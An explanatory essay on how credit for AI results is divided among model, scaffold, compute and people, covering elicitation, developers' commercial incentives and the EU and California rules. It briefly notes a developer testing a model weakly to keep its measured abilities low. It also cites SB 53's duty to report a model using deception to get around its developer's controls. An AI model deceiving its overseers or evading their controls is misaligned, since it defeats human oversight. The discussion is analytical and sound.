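# How incentives shape whether AI developers credit the model, its tooling or people, and how to check the credit

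## What produces an AI result: model, scaffold, computing power and people

Announcements of AI results usually credit a model with work such as proving a theorem, finding a security flaw or finishing a week of programming. Each result also depends on the software that ran the model, computing power, and people who chose the problem and checked the answer. Attribution is a stated or implied claim about how much the model, software, computing power and people each contributed. Developers have commercial and legal reasons to prefer some attributions over others, so these claims are worth checking.

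On 6 November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a question from 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. PSI's announcement, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), credits a research system that the company built, which runs a non-public model from the AI developer Anthropic. Does the result show what Anthropic's model can do, what PSI's system can do, or what the two can do together with the people who set them to work?

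The theorem is not in doubt, because Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has verified the proof, and human experts have gone through it and understood it. How the work was divided is much less clear. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, accepts the proof but writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he does not know what role PSI's software played compared with the model.

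### The parts and their names

A model is one named version or checkpoint (a saved state) of a trained network that turns an input into an output. On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary by the AI company Hugging Face. The model keeps no memory between calls, and to use a tool it can only output a request that another program must carry out.

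That other program is the scaffold, the software that runs a model as an agent, in a repeated loop of acting and taking in the results. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed a public leaderboard of AI agents, list what scaffolds manage: access to tools, the limited window of text the model sees, memory, standing instructions, calls to other models, repeated sampling with a vote among the answers, and rounds of self-criticism. Many sources call this software a harness. Some use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, but that distinction matters mostly to people who train models, and "scaffold" can cover both.

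Tools are the programs that the model can call through the scaffold, such as a code runner, a search engine or a proof checker like Lean. The system is the model, scaffold and tools together, as someone actually ran them. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's engineers write that when they test an agent, "we're evaluating the harness and the model working together".

Two more ingredients, run-time compute and human contribution, are easy to leave out of an announcement. Run-time compute is the computing power the system uses while it works on the task, excluding what went into training the model. People measure it in tokens (the word-sized or smaller chunks of text that a model handles), attempts, agents, hours or money. Human contribution is whatever people did for the result, such as choosing the problem, giving hints, redirecting the work, and selecting and checking outputs.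 The physicist Matthew Schwartz disclosed both unusually well in *Vibe physics* (2026), which describes how he guided Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, through a real calculation by text prompts alone. The work took over 110 drafts, 36 million tokens and more than 40 hours of processor time, and it produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year.

### A bug hunt, step by step

An invented example shows how each ingredient contributes. A security team wants to find flaws in an archive program, which unpacks compressed files. The program has 2,000 source files and about a million lines of code.

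An engineer picks the program because it opens files from strangers and nobody has audited it for years, so she already suspects it has a flaw. The scaffold then sends each of the program's code files to the model with a request to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it is to contain a flaw. The model produces the ratings, but whoever wrote the scaffold had the idea of asking for them.

The scaffold then starts five attempts on each of the 200 top-rated files, 1,000 in all. In each attempt, the model reads only what the scaffold gives it, starting with instructions, one file and a list of tools. When the model requests a second file, the scaffold fetches it. After a few rounds, the model guesses that the program uses a length written at the start of an archive without checking it, so a false length would make the program write past the end of its memory.

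So far this is only a plausible hypothesis. To test it, the model writes a malformed archive, and the scaffold feeds the archive to a tool, which is a copy of the program with a built-in memory checker. The archive triggers no error. The scaffold returns the log to the model, which corrects the archive, and the second version crashes the program.

Forty of the thousand attempts end in a crash. A script removes the duplicates, leaving nine. The engineer and a colleague read all nine, discard six that no attacker could reach, and send three to the program's maintainers, who confirm and fix them. The headline reads, "AI model finds three unknown flaws in popular archive program."

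The number of attempts can change the result even when the model stays the same. Suppose a single attempt on the right file has a 5% chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which evaluators call pass@*k*, is 1 − 0.95^*k*. That is about 23% for five attempts and over 99% for a hundred. A buyer who needs the system to work every time cares instead about the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed in three trials in a row only about 42% of the time.

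A hundred attempts help only if there is a way to tell which one worked. Here the memory checker does that with little effort. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found this kind of dependence in real tests. Extra compute helped most where an agent could check its own work, as in code or mathematics, while on a healthcare test every model levelled off within its usual budget.

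In one sense, the model clearly found the flaw. It produced the guess and the archive that proved it, and nobody had told it where the flaw was. But it would be wrong to conclude that the same model would find the flaw in a chat window with some code pasted in. It would also be wrong to expect three flaws from the next program, which an engineer won't have picked for being neglected.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that model and scaffold jointly produce every test score, yet people read the score as a fact about the model, a measure of the field's progress, or a fact about the agent as tested. Only the last reading, it argues, is well defined. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of the software repair problems in SWE-bench Pro under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Anthropic's own Claude Code.

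### Necessity, difference and credit

People who disagree about what produced a result are often answering different questions.

Necessity is a weak basis for assigning credit, because something can be necessary to a result and also available to everyone. An agent can't fix software without some way of running code, for example, but no one would credit that in a headline. The bug hunt needed nearly everything involved in it: the model, the loop, the memory checker and the engineer. PSI's proof also needed earlier mathematics, since PSI states that the proof builds on ideas of Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others.

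A more useful question is what caused the improvement over last year. Suppose last year's model in last year's scaffold finds none of the three flaws. The new model in the old scaffold finds one, the old model in the new scaffold also finds one, and the new model in the new scaffold finds all three. If the model is upgraded first, it appears to account for one flaw and the scaffold for two. Upgrading the scaffold first reverses those numbers. One of the three flaws (3 − 1 − 1 + 0) is found only when both are new. This is an interaction, the part of a result that depends on a particular pairing and can't be credited to either component alone. Anyone who divides the credit for all three flaws between the model and the scaffold has to choose how to assign that one, and usually doesn't mention the choice.

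More compute can also produce a better result. AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated attacks against computer networks. With the budget held at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step attack rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no special skill needed from the operator. AISI varied the model and the budget separately, so it could show that both mattered. Outsiders can't run the same comparison for PSI's proof while the model remains unreleased and unnamed.

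Experiments can't settle who deserves credit, because that depends on effort, judgement, originality and who answers for mistakes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), reports from PSI's project notes that AI models generated the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof. David Turturean of PSI, who built the system, reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for its correctness. Aaronson names Turturean and Jim Halverson as leaders of the effort and congratulates them both, the company and Claude. Those congratulations seem reasonable, but they are a poor guide to what would happen if someone else ran the same model.

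### Who needs the split, and for what

A buyer choosing a product has the least need to know how credit for a result is split, because what matters is how well the whole system does the buyer's own work, and at what price. The split starts to matter when the buyer rents only a model and supplies the scaffold, or expects to change models later. Gundlach and colleagues found cases where switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They also found that some scaffolds helped some models and hurt others, and they caution that the specialised ones may be overfitted to their tests.

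Forecasters who want to know which trend to extend usually rely on fixed-scaffold comparisons, which run different models in the same scaffold. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, mostly uses two scaffolds of its own. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that this misses much of the recent real-world gain, which it attributes to Claude Code and to Codex, OpenAI's counterpart. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a very simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, about what chance would give, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. The objection therefore looks wrong for those two models on tasks that an agent does alone. It may still hold for daily use, where a person checks in on the work, which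 METR notes is how the commercial scaffolds are mostly used.

Regulators have to decide whom their rules should cover. Rules for the company that trained the model make sense if the dangerous ability comes with the model, but they miss the source of the danger if an ordinary model becomes dangerous in someone else's scaffold. Developers face the same question in their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie stricter safeguards to stated levels of dangerous capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's own capability test gives only a lower bound, because an outsider with a better scaffold or more compute can exceed the result. The paper grants that this is also the best argument for restricting access to the model.

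So the buyer and the regulator need different tests. Gundlach and colleagues advise testing with the scaffold that people will really use to measure typical use, and trying several scaffolds and taking the best to measure the maximum. Neither test helps much with assigning scientific credit, for which a scientist needs a record of who did what, like the one Schwartz gave.

### Elicitation, and errors in both directions

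Trying several scaffolds and taking the best is a form of elicitation, which means using prompts, scaffolds, tools and compute to get a model's best performance in a test. Under-elicitation is testing with too little of this effort, so the test understates what the model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

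Only some failures are signs of under-elicitation. METR (2024) separates spurious failures from real ones in guidelines for evaluators, which it described as informed guesses. A failure is spurious if a bug in the scaffold cuts off the task instructions, or if the agent submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. The evaluator should repair such a failure or count the run as a success. A failure is real if the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept and no fix is obvious. In the archive hunt, a scaffold that dropped the last third of every long file might never show the model the faulty code. A report that the model found nothing would then be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the model could recognize the fault.

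A tight token budget also distorts results, but less visibly. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the strongest models, it was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a forecaster who uses the smaller-budget figures underestimates both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

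The opposite error is to give the model too much credit. The engineer may have pointed it at the right function. The flaw may have been described somewhere in its training data, in which case the model recalled it rather than discovered it. METR tells evaluators to look for evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotation of known solutions. Or the team may have run a thousand attempts and published the one that worked.

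An under-elicited baseline also makes later improvements look larger than they are. If last year's team gave its model too few tokens, this year's scaffold will look impressive just for allowing enough, and if a new model is released alongside a repaired scaffold, people will credit the model for the repair. For this reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, holds that a capability claim which omits how the testers elicited the performance is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Success proves that the system, as run, could do the task, but failure proves much less.

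Checking an attribution therefore starts with what the claimant stands to gain, first in the market and then under laws, safety frameworks and the rules of scientific credit. A motive is a reason to look harder, but it does not make the claim false. The next step is to examine the wording of the announcement, and announcements about software agents offer the most practice at this. After that come the measurements, especially crossed comparisons, which run several models in each of several scaffolds so that formulas can divide up the variation in scores. Anthropic's claims for its model Claude Mythos Preview are a test case for these methods in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is one in mathematics. The remaining question is how much of an attribution an outsider can verify without access to the model, the logs or the people.

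## Identifying what the claimant gains commercially

Before reading the evidence for a claim, a reader can write down what the claimant sells and which attribution would help to sell it. The order matters because almost any announcement looks self-serving to someone who looks for a motive afterwards. A prediction made beforehand can fail, and the reader learns something if it does.

The Aaronson-Ambainis proof is a simple first exercise. PSI built a research system around another company's model. If the model was mostly responsible for the proof, anyone else with access to it could hope for similar results, so PSI gains more when its own system gets the credit. We would therefore expect PSI to put its system first, and its announcement does. That doesn't count against PSI, which would have written much the same thing if the system had made the difference. But knowing the incentive, the reader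 can ask for a comparison with the same model working on the same problem in a plain scaffold.

### Predictions for four kinds of claimant

Most attribution claims come from laboratories that train large models (such as Anthropic and OpenAI), from companies that build scaffolds on those models, and from evaluators who test both. They sell different things, so they hope for different attributions.

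| Claimant | What it sells | Attribution that would help it | Who could catch a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory selling model access | Use of a model, usually priced by the token | The model, presented as generally capable | Developers who run the model in their own scaffolds |
| Laboratory that also sells agents | The model, and its own scaffold around it | Either one, probably whichever it is launching | Users who try the same model in an outside agent |
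| Company building on others' models | A scaffold, sometimes with a model it has trained further | The scaffold or the extra training, rather than the base model | The base model's developer, and rivals who use the same base |
| Evaluator | Measurements, which bring funding, reputation and early access to models | A clear gap between named models, or a striking finding about risk | Other evaluators who repeat the test in a different scaffold |

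Laboratories that also sell agents are the hardest to predict, because they benefit from crediting either the model or the agent. In its October 2026 application to list its shares, Anthropic describes its offer as "models, platform, and applications" (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The applications include Claude Code, its programming agent, and Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic credits a model, Claude Opus 5.5, with cutting customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and credits Claude Code with having "shifted the market's understanding of what an AI system could do". Predicting that Anthropic will credit the product it is launching that week is more useful than predicting that it will praise one of its own products, which is almost certain to be right and so tells us little.

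Evaluators can get attention by reporting an alarming result, but those that need early access to unreleased models also have a reason to stay on good terms with the labs. Some evaluators have products of their own, as the security company AISLE did when it tested how far existing models could match Anthropic's cybersecurity results.

### Why credit to a model is worth money

When a laboratory credits a programming result to its model rather than to a scaffold designed to repair software, buyers may expect gains in fields that nobody has tested, because a better model might also help with contracts, accounts or chemistry. Investors may expect higher future revenue for the same reason.

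Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives an idea of how much revenue is at stake. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about $13.1 billion of the $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from enterprises that pay by usage. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, reports that models less than about six months old brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Customers move to new models quickly, so each expensive generation has to earn back its cost while it is still new.

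Anthropic's spending also gives it a reason to credit its models. In that half-year it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, about four times the $2.4 billion that Kahn gives as the cost of serving customers. Investors who fund this must believe that the next model will be much better than the current one, and crediting a result to the model supports that belief more directly than crediting it to a clever scaffold. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, describes buying the shares as partly a bet that Anthropic can keep delivering models good enough to justify premium prices while cheaper alternatives improve.

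Other analysts of the company's finances give more weight to its agents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the revenue growth to Claude Code and Cowork. The investment-research firm PitchBook, writing before the filing in *Anthropic* (2026), sees Claude Code as the source of the lasting advantage because customers have built it into their software pipelines and compliance procedures. Its analysts expect a benchmark lead to halve within six to 12 months, whereas the cost of switching to another product lasts.

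These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a customer who runs a new model inside Claude Code adds to the revenue of both. Because of this interaction, revenue by age of model doesn't show whether customers came for the model or for the agent. OpenAI has no prospectus to compare, since Parekh expects the company to list only in 2027.

### Why credit to a scaffold is worth money

When a company builds on someone else's model, its competitors can rent the same model. By crediting its scaffold, the company can suggest that it has an advantage they lack.

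LangChain, which makes software for building agents, reported that its coding agent rose from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. LangChain changed only the instructions, the tools and the code that runs between steps, and kept OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex as the model. Floyd notes in a newsletter essay on scaffolds that this moved the agent from outside the top 30 into the top five.

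This is the result LangChain would like to report, but it is also decent evidence, because a disinterested tester would have held the model fixed too. LangChain's interest still raises the questions of whether the first version of the scaffold was unusually weak, whether the improved one used more tokens, and whether the same changes would help on tasks outside the benchmark. Because LangChain didn't vary the model, the result can't show that scaffolds matter more than models, though people who sell scaffolds might like to read it that way.

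Floyd also relays a sharper argument from Adam Elkassas of the company pre.dev. Elkassas argues that laboratories earn money from the tokens customers use, so independent scaffold makers have a stronger reason to cut waste and should end up with better scaffolds. Floyd treats this as a hypothesis and says the evidence can't prove it. Floyd proposes testing it by comparing the laboratories' scaffolds with independent ones on success, tokens, delay and cost, using the same model and task.

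Anthropic advertised a 40% lower cost per task for Opus 5.5, which is slight evidence against the hypothesis that it simply wants to sell more tokens. The evidence is only slight because customers may respond to cheaper tasks by running more of them, which could increase revenue from usage.

### How a hidden component changes the credit

Readers tend to credit whatever the announcement names. If a laboratory names the model and keeps the scaffold secret, readers will credit the model, even though no one has said anything false. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a reader who saw only Claude Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code would credit the model with all of it, including the 9.5 points that Claude Code added over the standardised scaffold.

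A well-described scaffold is much easier to copy than a trained model, so a laboratory may keep the details of its scaffold secret to stop competitors copying it. Secrecy alone is poor evidence that a company wanted to mislead anyone about credit.

In the dispute over Composer 2, by contrast, the hidden component was a model. Cursor, a company known for a code editor with a built-in agent, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own new model. The launch materials didn't name the outside model underneath, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. It was Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for others to download and build on. A developer called Fynn revealed this after finding an internal identifier for Kimi K2.5 in responses from Cursor's API, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s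 Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

Cursor confirmed that it had used Moonshot's Kimi model as a base. Moonshot said the use was authorised through a commercial partnership arranged by the hosting company Fireworks AI, so the complaint was about credit rather than theft. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". The omission fits what the table would predict for a company building on others' models, but it also fits an oversight, and no public evidence shows which explanation is right.

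Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson then said that roughly a quarter of the computing power used to train the final model had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. The disclosure was useful, though it also made Cursor's contribution look large. The figure measures computing power, not how much each stage of training added to the model's abilities. The Kimi quarter might have produced most of the model's knowledge of code, or rather little of its skill with Cursor's tools. To find out how much the extra training added, someone would have to run Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 in the same scaffold, and ideally in a second one as well, in case Cursor had trained its model to suit its own.

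Cursor kept its promise to be clearer about the origins of future models. Its 18 May launch post for Composer 2.5 names Kimi K2.5 as the base, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026). Naming the base doesn't seem to have hurt the product's reception. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Composer 2.5 as rivalling Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price.

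### Anthropic's limits on outside agents

A laboratory that sells both a model and an agent can also influence which scaffolds people use. In early 2026 many Claude subscribers connected their flat-rate plans to OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that keeps agents running for long periods. Anthropic ended this on 4 April. InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026) quotes an email in which the company told subscribers that "third-party harnesses like OpenClaw connected to your Claude account will draw from extra ...".

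Subscribers could still use Claude through outside scaffolds by buying additional usage or paying by the token, and they received a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* describes a related rule in Anthropic's developer documentation that barred outside companies from offering Claude logins or subscription allowances in their own products without approval.

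Anthropic may have wanted to favour its own agents. The change applied only to other companies' software, so a subscriber could now run the same model more cheaply in Claude Code than in OpenClaw. Anthropic's explanation was that an agent working around the clock uses far more computing power than a flat fee covers. Some users faced bills up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), which fits this explanation well and suggests how heavily the flat rate had subsidised them. OpenClaw's creator called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers, but he had joined OpenAI in February and so had an interest too.

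Cost seems enough to explain the decision, though it doesn't rule out the other motive, and there is no sign that Anthropic was thinking about who would get credit for results. The episode also complicates Elkassas's argument, because customers bear the cost of a wasteful scaffold only when they pay by the token. Anthropic bears it when they pay a flat fee, so it has good reason to want its own scaffold to be economical.

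The change still matters when weighing users' reports. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the building blocks it offers developers "are the same ones we use to build our own applications". That may well be true, but after April the prices differed for subscribers. A subscriber who says that Claude "works better" in Claude Code may partly mean that they can afford to let it work longer there.

### When danger helps to sell a model

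When a laboratory says that its model is too dangerous for general release, it implicitly credits the model with the dangerous ability. It also implies that rivals couldn't easily get the same ability by putting an ordinary model in a better scaffold. The warning justifies restricted access, makes that access more desirable, and attracts a lot of press.

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability had this last effect. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, called the model "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he later withdrew the line as an overstatement. The exaggeration was his own and he had no model to sell, so a reader who checks only the laboratory's motives will miss some exaggerated claims.

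However, a company can't sell a model widely while withholding it, and talk of danger may frighten investors and regulators. Readers of Anthropic's prospectus disagree about how it handled this. Fried writes that the company "wants every investor to know" about existential risks to humanity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds those risks mentioned only briefly and thinks that Anthropic plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. If warnings were mainly a sales technique, a document written to sell shares would be a natural place for them, so Mowshowitz's reading counts against the cynical view, but only slightly, because companies also write the risk section of a prospectus with lawsuits in mind.

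### What keeps the claims in check

Kahn reports that Anthropic's contracts let many customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. McEachran (2026) reports in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that the company's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic could therefore lose substantial revenue if it disappointed a few large customers.

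Some evidence suggests that customers do react to quality. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with rivals' in practice, but he also mentions concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. We therefore can't tell from that quarter how much of the slowdown came from quality.

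Customers test the whole product. A bank that tries Claude Code for a month learns whether it works on the bank's own code but very little about why. Customer testing should therefore make a false claim about what a product can do much riskier than a false claim about which part deserves the credit. The people likely to notice a false claim about credit are those who put the model into their own scaffold or swap models inside one scaffold.

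Resellers are a poor substitute for such people. Praise for Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft is no more independent than praise from Anthropic, because their cloud marketplaces handled nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue and, as Fried points out, the three companies are also its investors, suppliers and competitors.

Rivals and curious outsiders can check only what they have access to. Fynn could examine Composer 2 because Cursor had put it on sale, and anyone can rebuild a scaffold if its maker has published the details. Neither check is possible when the developer hasn't released the model and keeps the scaffold secret.

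A company can also stake its reputation on a claim that others can verify later. Anthropic did this with security flaws that Mythos had reportedly found and that were still too dangerous to describe. It published a hash of each report, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text that doesn't reveal it. Once the flaw is fixed and the report is public, outsiders can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the report when it published the hash. Wiblin takes this as a sign of confidence, since failing to produce the reports would hurt the company's credibility. He seems right as far as the existence of the flaws is concerned, but a hash can't show whether the model, the scaffold or an engineer found them.

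Finally, an omission may have no motive. Leaderboards and comparison charts usually give each model one row and one number, and people who report results follow that format. The *Frontier Lag* audit criticizes academics for leaving out test details, and academics seldom have a model to sell, so custom must explain at least some of the omissions. Comparing many announcements by the same company can help distinguish custom from intent. A company following custom will leave out the scaffold whether or not the detail would help it. If it describes its scaffolds in full when the comparison is flattering and omits them when it isn't, custom is a much less convincing explanation.

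### How to use an interest as evidence

A claimant's commercial interest should determine how much checking the claim needs, but it is not evidence for or against the claim. A small calculation shows why both points hold.

Suppose that a reader starts with even odds that a new model, and not its scaffold, was mainly responsible for a result. A claimant with nothing at stake might credit the model in 90% of cases where the model was responsible and in 10% of cases where it wasn't. Hearing that claimant credit the model should move the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. A claimant who sells the model might credit it in 95% of the first kind of case and 60% of the second. The odds then become 95:60, a probability of about 61%. The general formula is

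odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false).

A commercial interest makes the seller more likely to credit the model even when the model was not responsible, which weakens the statement as evidence. In the extreme case, the seller credits the model whatever happened, so the likelihood ratio is one and a reader who started at 50% stays there. The statement would lower that probability only if the seller were more likely to credit the model when it was not responsible than when it was, and a wish to sell the model gives no reason to expect that. Rejecting a claim because the claimant profits from it is therefore a mistake.

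A claimant's statement is weaker evidence when the claimant gains commercially from it, so measurements have to make up the difference. They can do so fully, because the value of a good measurement depends little on who wanted the result. Lean's verification of PSI's theorem would be just as strong if PSI stood to make a fortune from it, but it covers only the theorem, not PSI's account of how the work was divided.

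The same formula gives extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest, provided the speaker loses something by making them. Cursor's naming of Kimi K2.5 in May is a weak example, because everyone who cared already knew by then. A scaffold company that said, before anyone asked, that its results came mostly from the model would be much more credible.

A company's silence can also be informative, but only if the company would have gained from making a claim and had done the work that could support one. OpenAI hadn't claimed that GPT-5.5 was finding severe new flaws on the scale Anthropic reported for Mythos. Wiblin guesses that GPT-5.5 was less capable, because OpenAI would have gained from such a claim. He also allows that OpenAI may not have tried very hard, and nobody outside the company could rule that out without knowing what it had tried.

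## Identifying what laws, safety frameworks and credit rules reward

A company that wants buyers to credit its model may want a regulator to credit something else, because laws and policies attach duties, penalties and rights to particular things, such as a trained network, a finished product, a statement to investors or a human inventor. After writing down what the claimant sells, a reader can ask what each applicable rule regulates, which attribution would reduce the claimant's duties, and which would expose it to penalties.

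Many of these rules depend on facts that a press release can't change, such as how much computing power went into training. The wording of a press release still matters, because regulators and courts can use it as evidence of what a company knew, and because several rules leave room to argue about how much a model contributed.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models and providers of AI systems. It defines a general-purpose model as one that has "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and can be built into many other products (definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*). The European Commission's working test is whether the model took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language,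 or images or video from text. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore falls under the rules for models, and Claude Code falls under the rules for systems.

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and give information to the companies that build on it. A provider whose model carries "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the Act's Code of Practice expected only 5 to 15 providers to have these extra duties and warned that the threshold might soon stop serving its purpose.

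For systems, the strictest duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, but the EU postponed most of those duties in July 2026, when it amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. For now, a developer takes on fewer duties by presenting an ability as a product's than as a model's. A provider whose model is above the 10^25 threshold may also argue that the model is an exception and carries no systemic risk. Attributing alarming results to the scaffold would support that argument, but less than it first appears, because the Act's criteria for judging a model include its autonomy and the tools it can use.

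A company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. If the modifier can't know or estimate that figure, and the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

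Cursor defended Composer 2 by saying that only a quarter of the training compute went into the Kimi base. If so, Cursor's share was three times the original training compute, or nine times the threshold in this test. Cursor would then have a model provider's duties if it offers the model in the EU, so a company trying to minimise those duties would have emphasised Kimi's contribution instead of its own.

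Scaffolds don't count in this calculation. LangChain improved its agent without training anything, so by the Commission's measure it did not modify the model. The test also doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick explains that further training by that developer belongs to the same model's life cycle and never produces a new model, even if the update is given a new name.

In the EU, who supervises an AI system also depends on who built its parts. Under the July amendments, the AI Office has exclusive responsibility when the model and the system built on it come from the same provider or group, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Claude Code meets that condition, but a scaffold built on another provider's model would usually fall to national authorities.

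A developer might still try to keep a model's measured abilities low by testing it badly. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains safety rules that providers of systemic-risk models can sign to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code's Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both what potential misusers could do and how people will use the model. Examples include adjusting test-time compute, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

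A signatory that tests only the bare model and attributes any further ability to its customers' scaffolds has therefore not done what it promised. It can still dispute which misusers are realistic and what software they would have. In its November 2025 comparison of eight developers, the institute did find useful disclosures, including flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results from five attempts at some tests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

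The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For an evaluation, the Commission can request far more than an outside reader of an announcement can get. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other means, including source code, according to a European Union text on the procedure.

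### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, which it defines as models trained using more than 10^26 operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards that total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by calling a large retraining an adjustment. The total doesn't include run-time compute or scaffolds.

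Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Improving the agent software around an unchanged model doesn't clearly trigger either duty. A developer therefore has less to publish when a jump in performance comes from its agent software, which gives it a reason to credit the software.

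SB 53's treatment of harm creates a similar incentive. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It excludes harm from a model "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If an agent carried out an attack, its developer would therefore benefit from blaming the scaffold. That defence would be harder to make if the developer had earlier announced that the model could do such things by itself.

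The duty to report incidents has an exception with the same effect. A developer must report a model's use of deception to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happened in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. Whether the behaviour came from the model or the test is therefore a legal question as well as a scientific one.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators added this exemption while narrowing the bill, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1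 million per violation. Only large developers face this penalty, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

In principle, the rule covers exaggerating risk as well as downplaying it. A developer could break it by claiming a catastrophic hacking ability it knew its model lacked, or by falsely saying that only experts could use a real one. The rule wouldn't normally cover false credit for a theorem, since the statement isn't about catastrophic risk. It also wouldn't normally cover statements by a company that only builds scaffolds, as PSI did for its proof, because such a company trains no frontier model.

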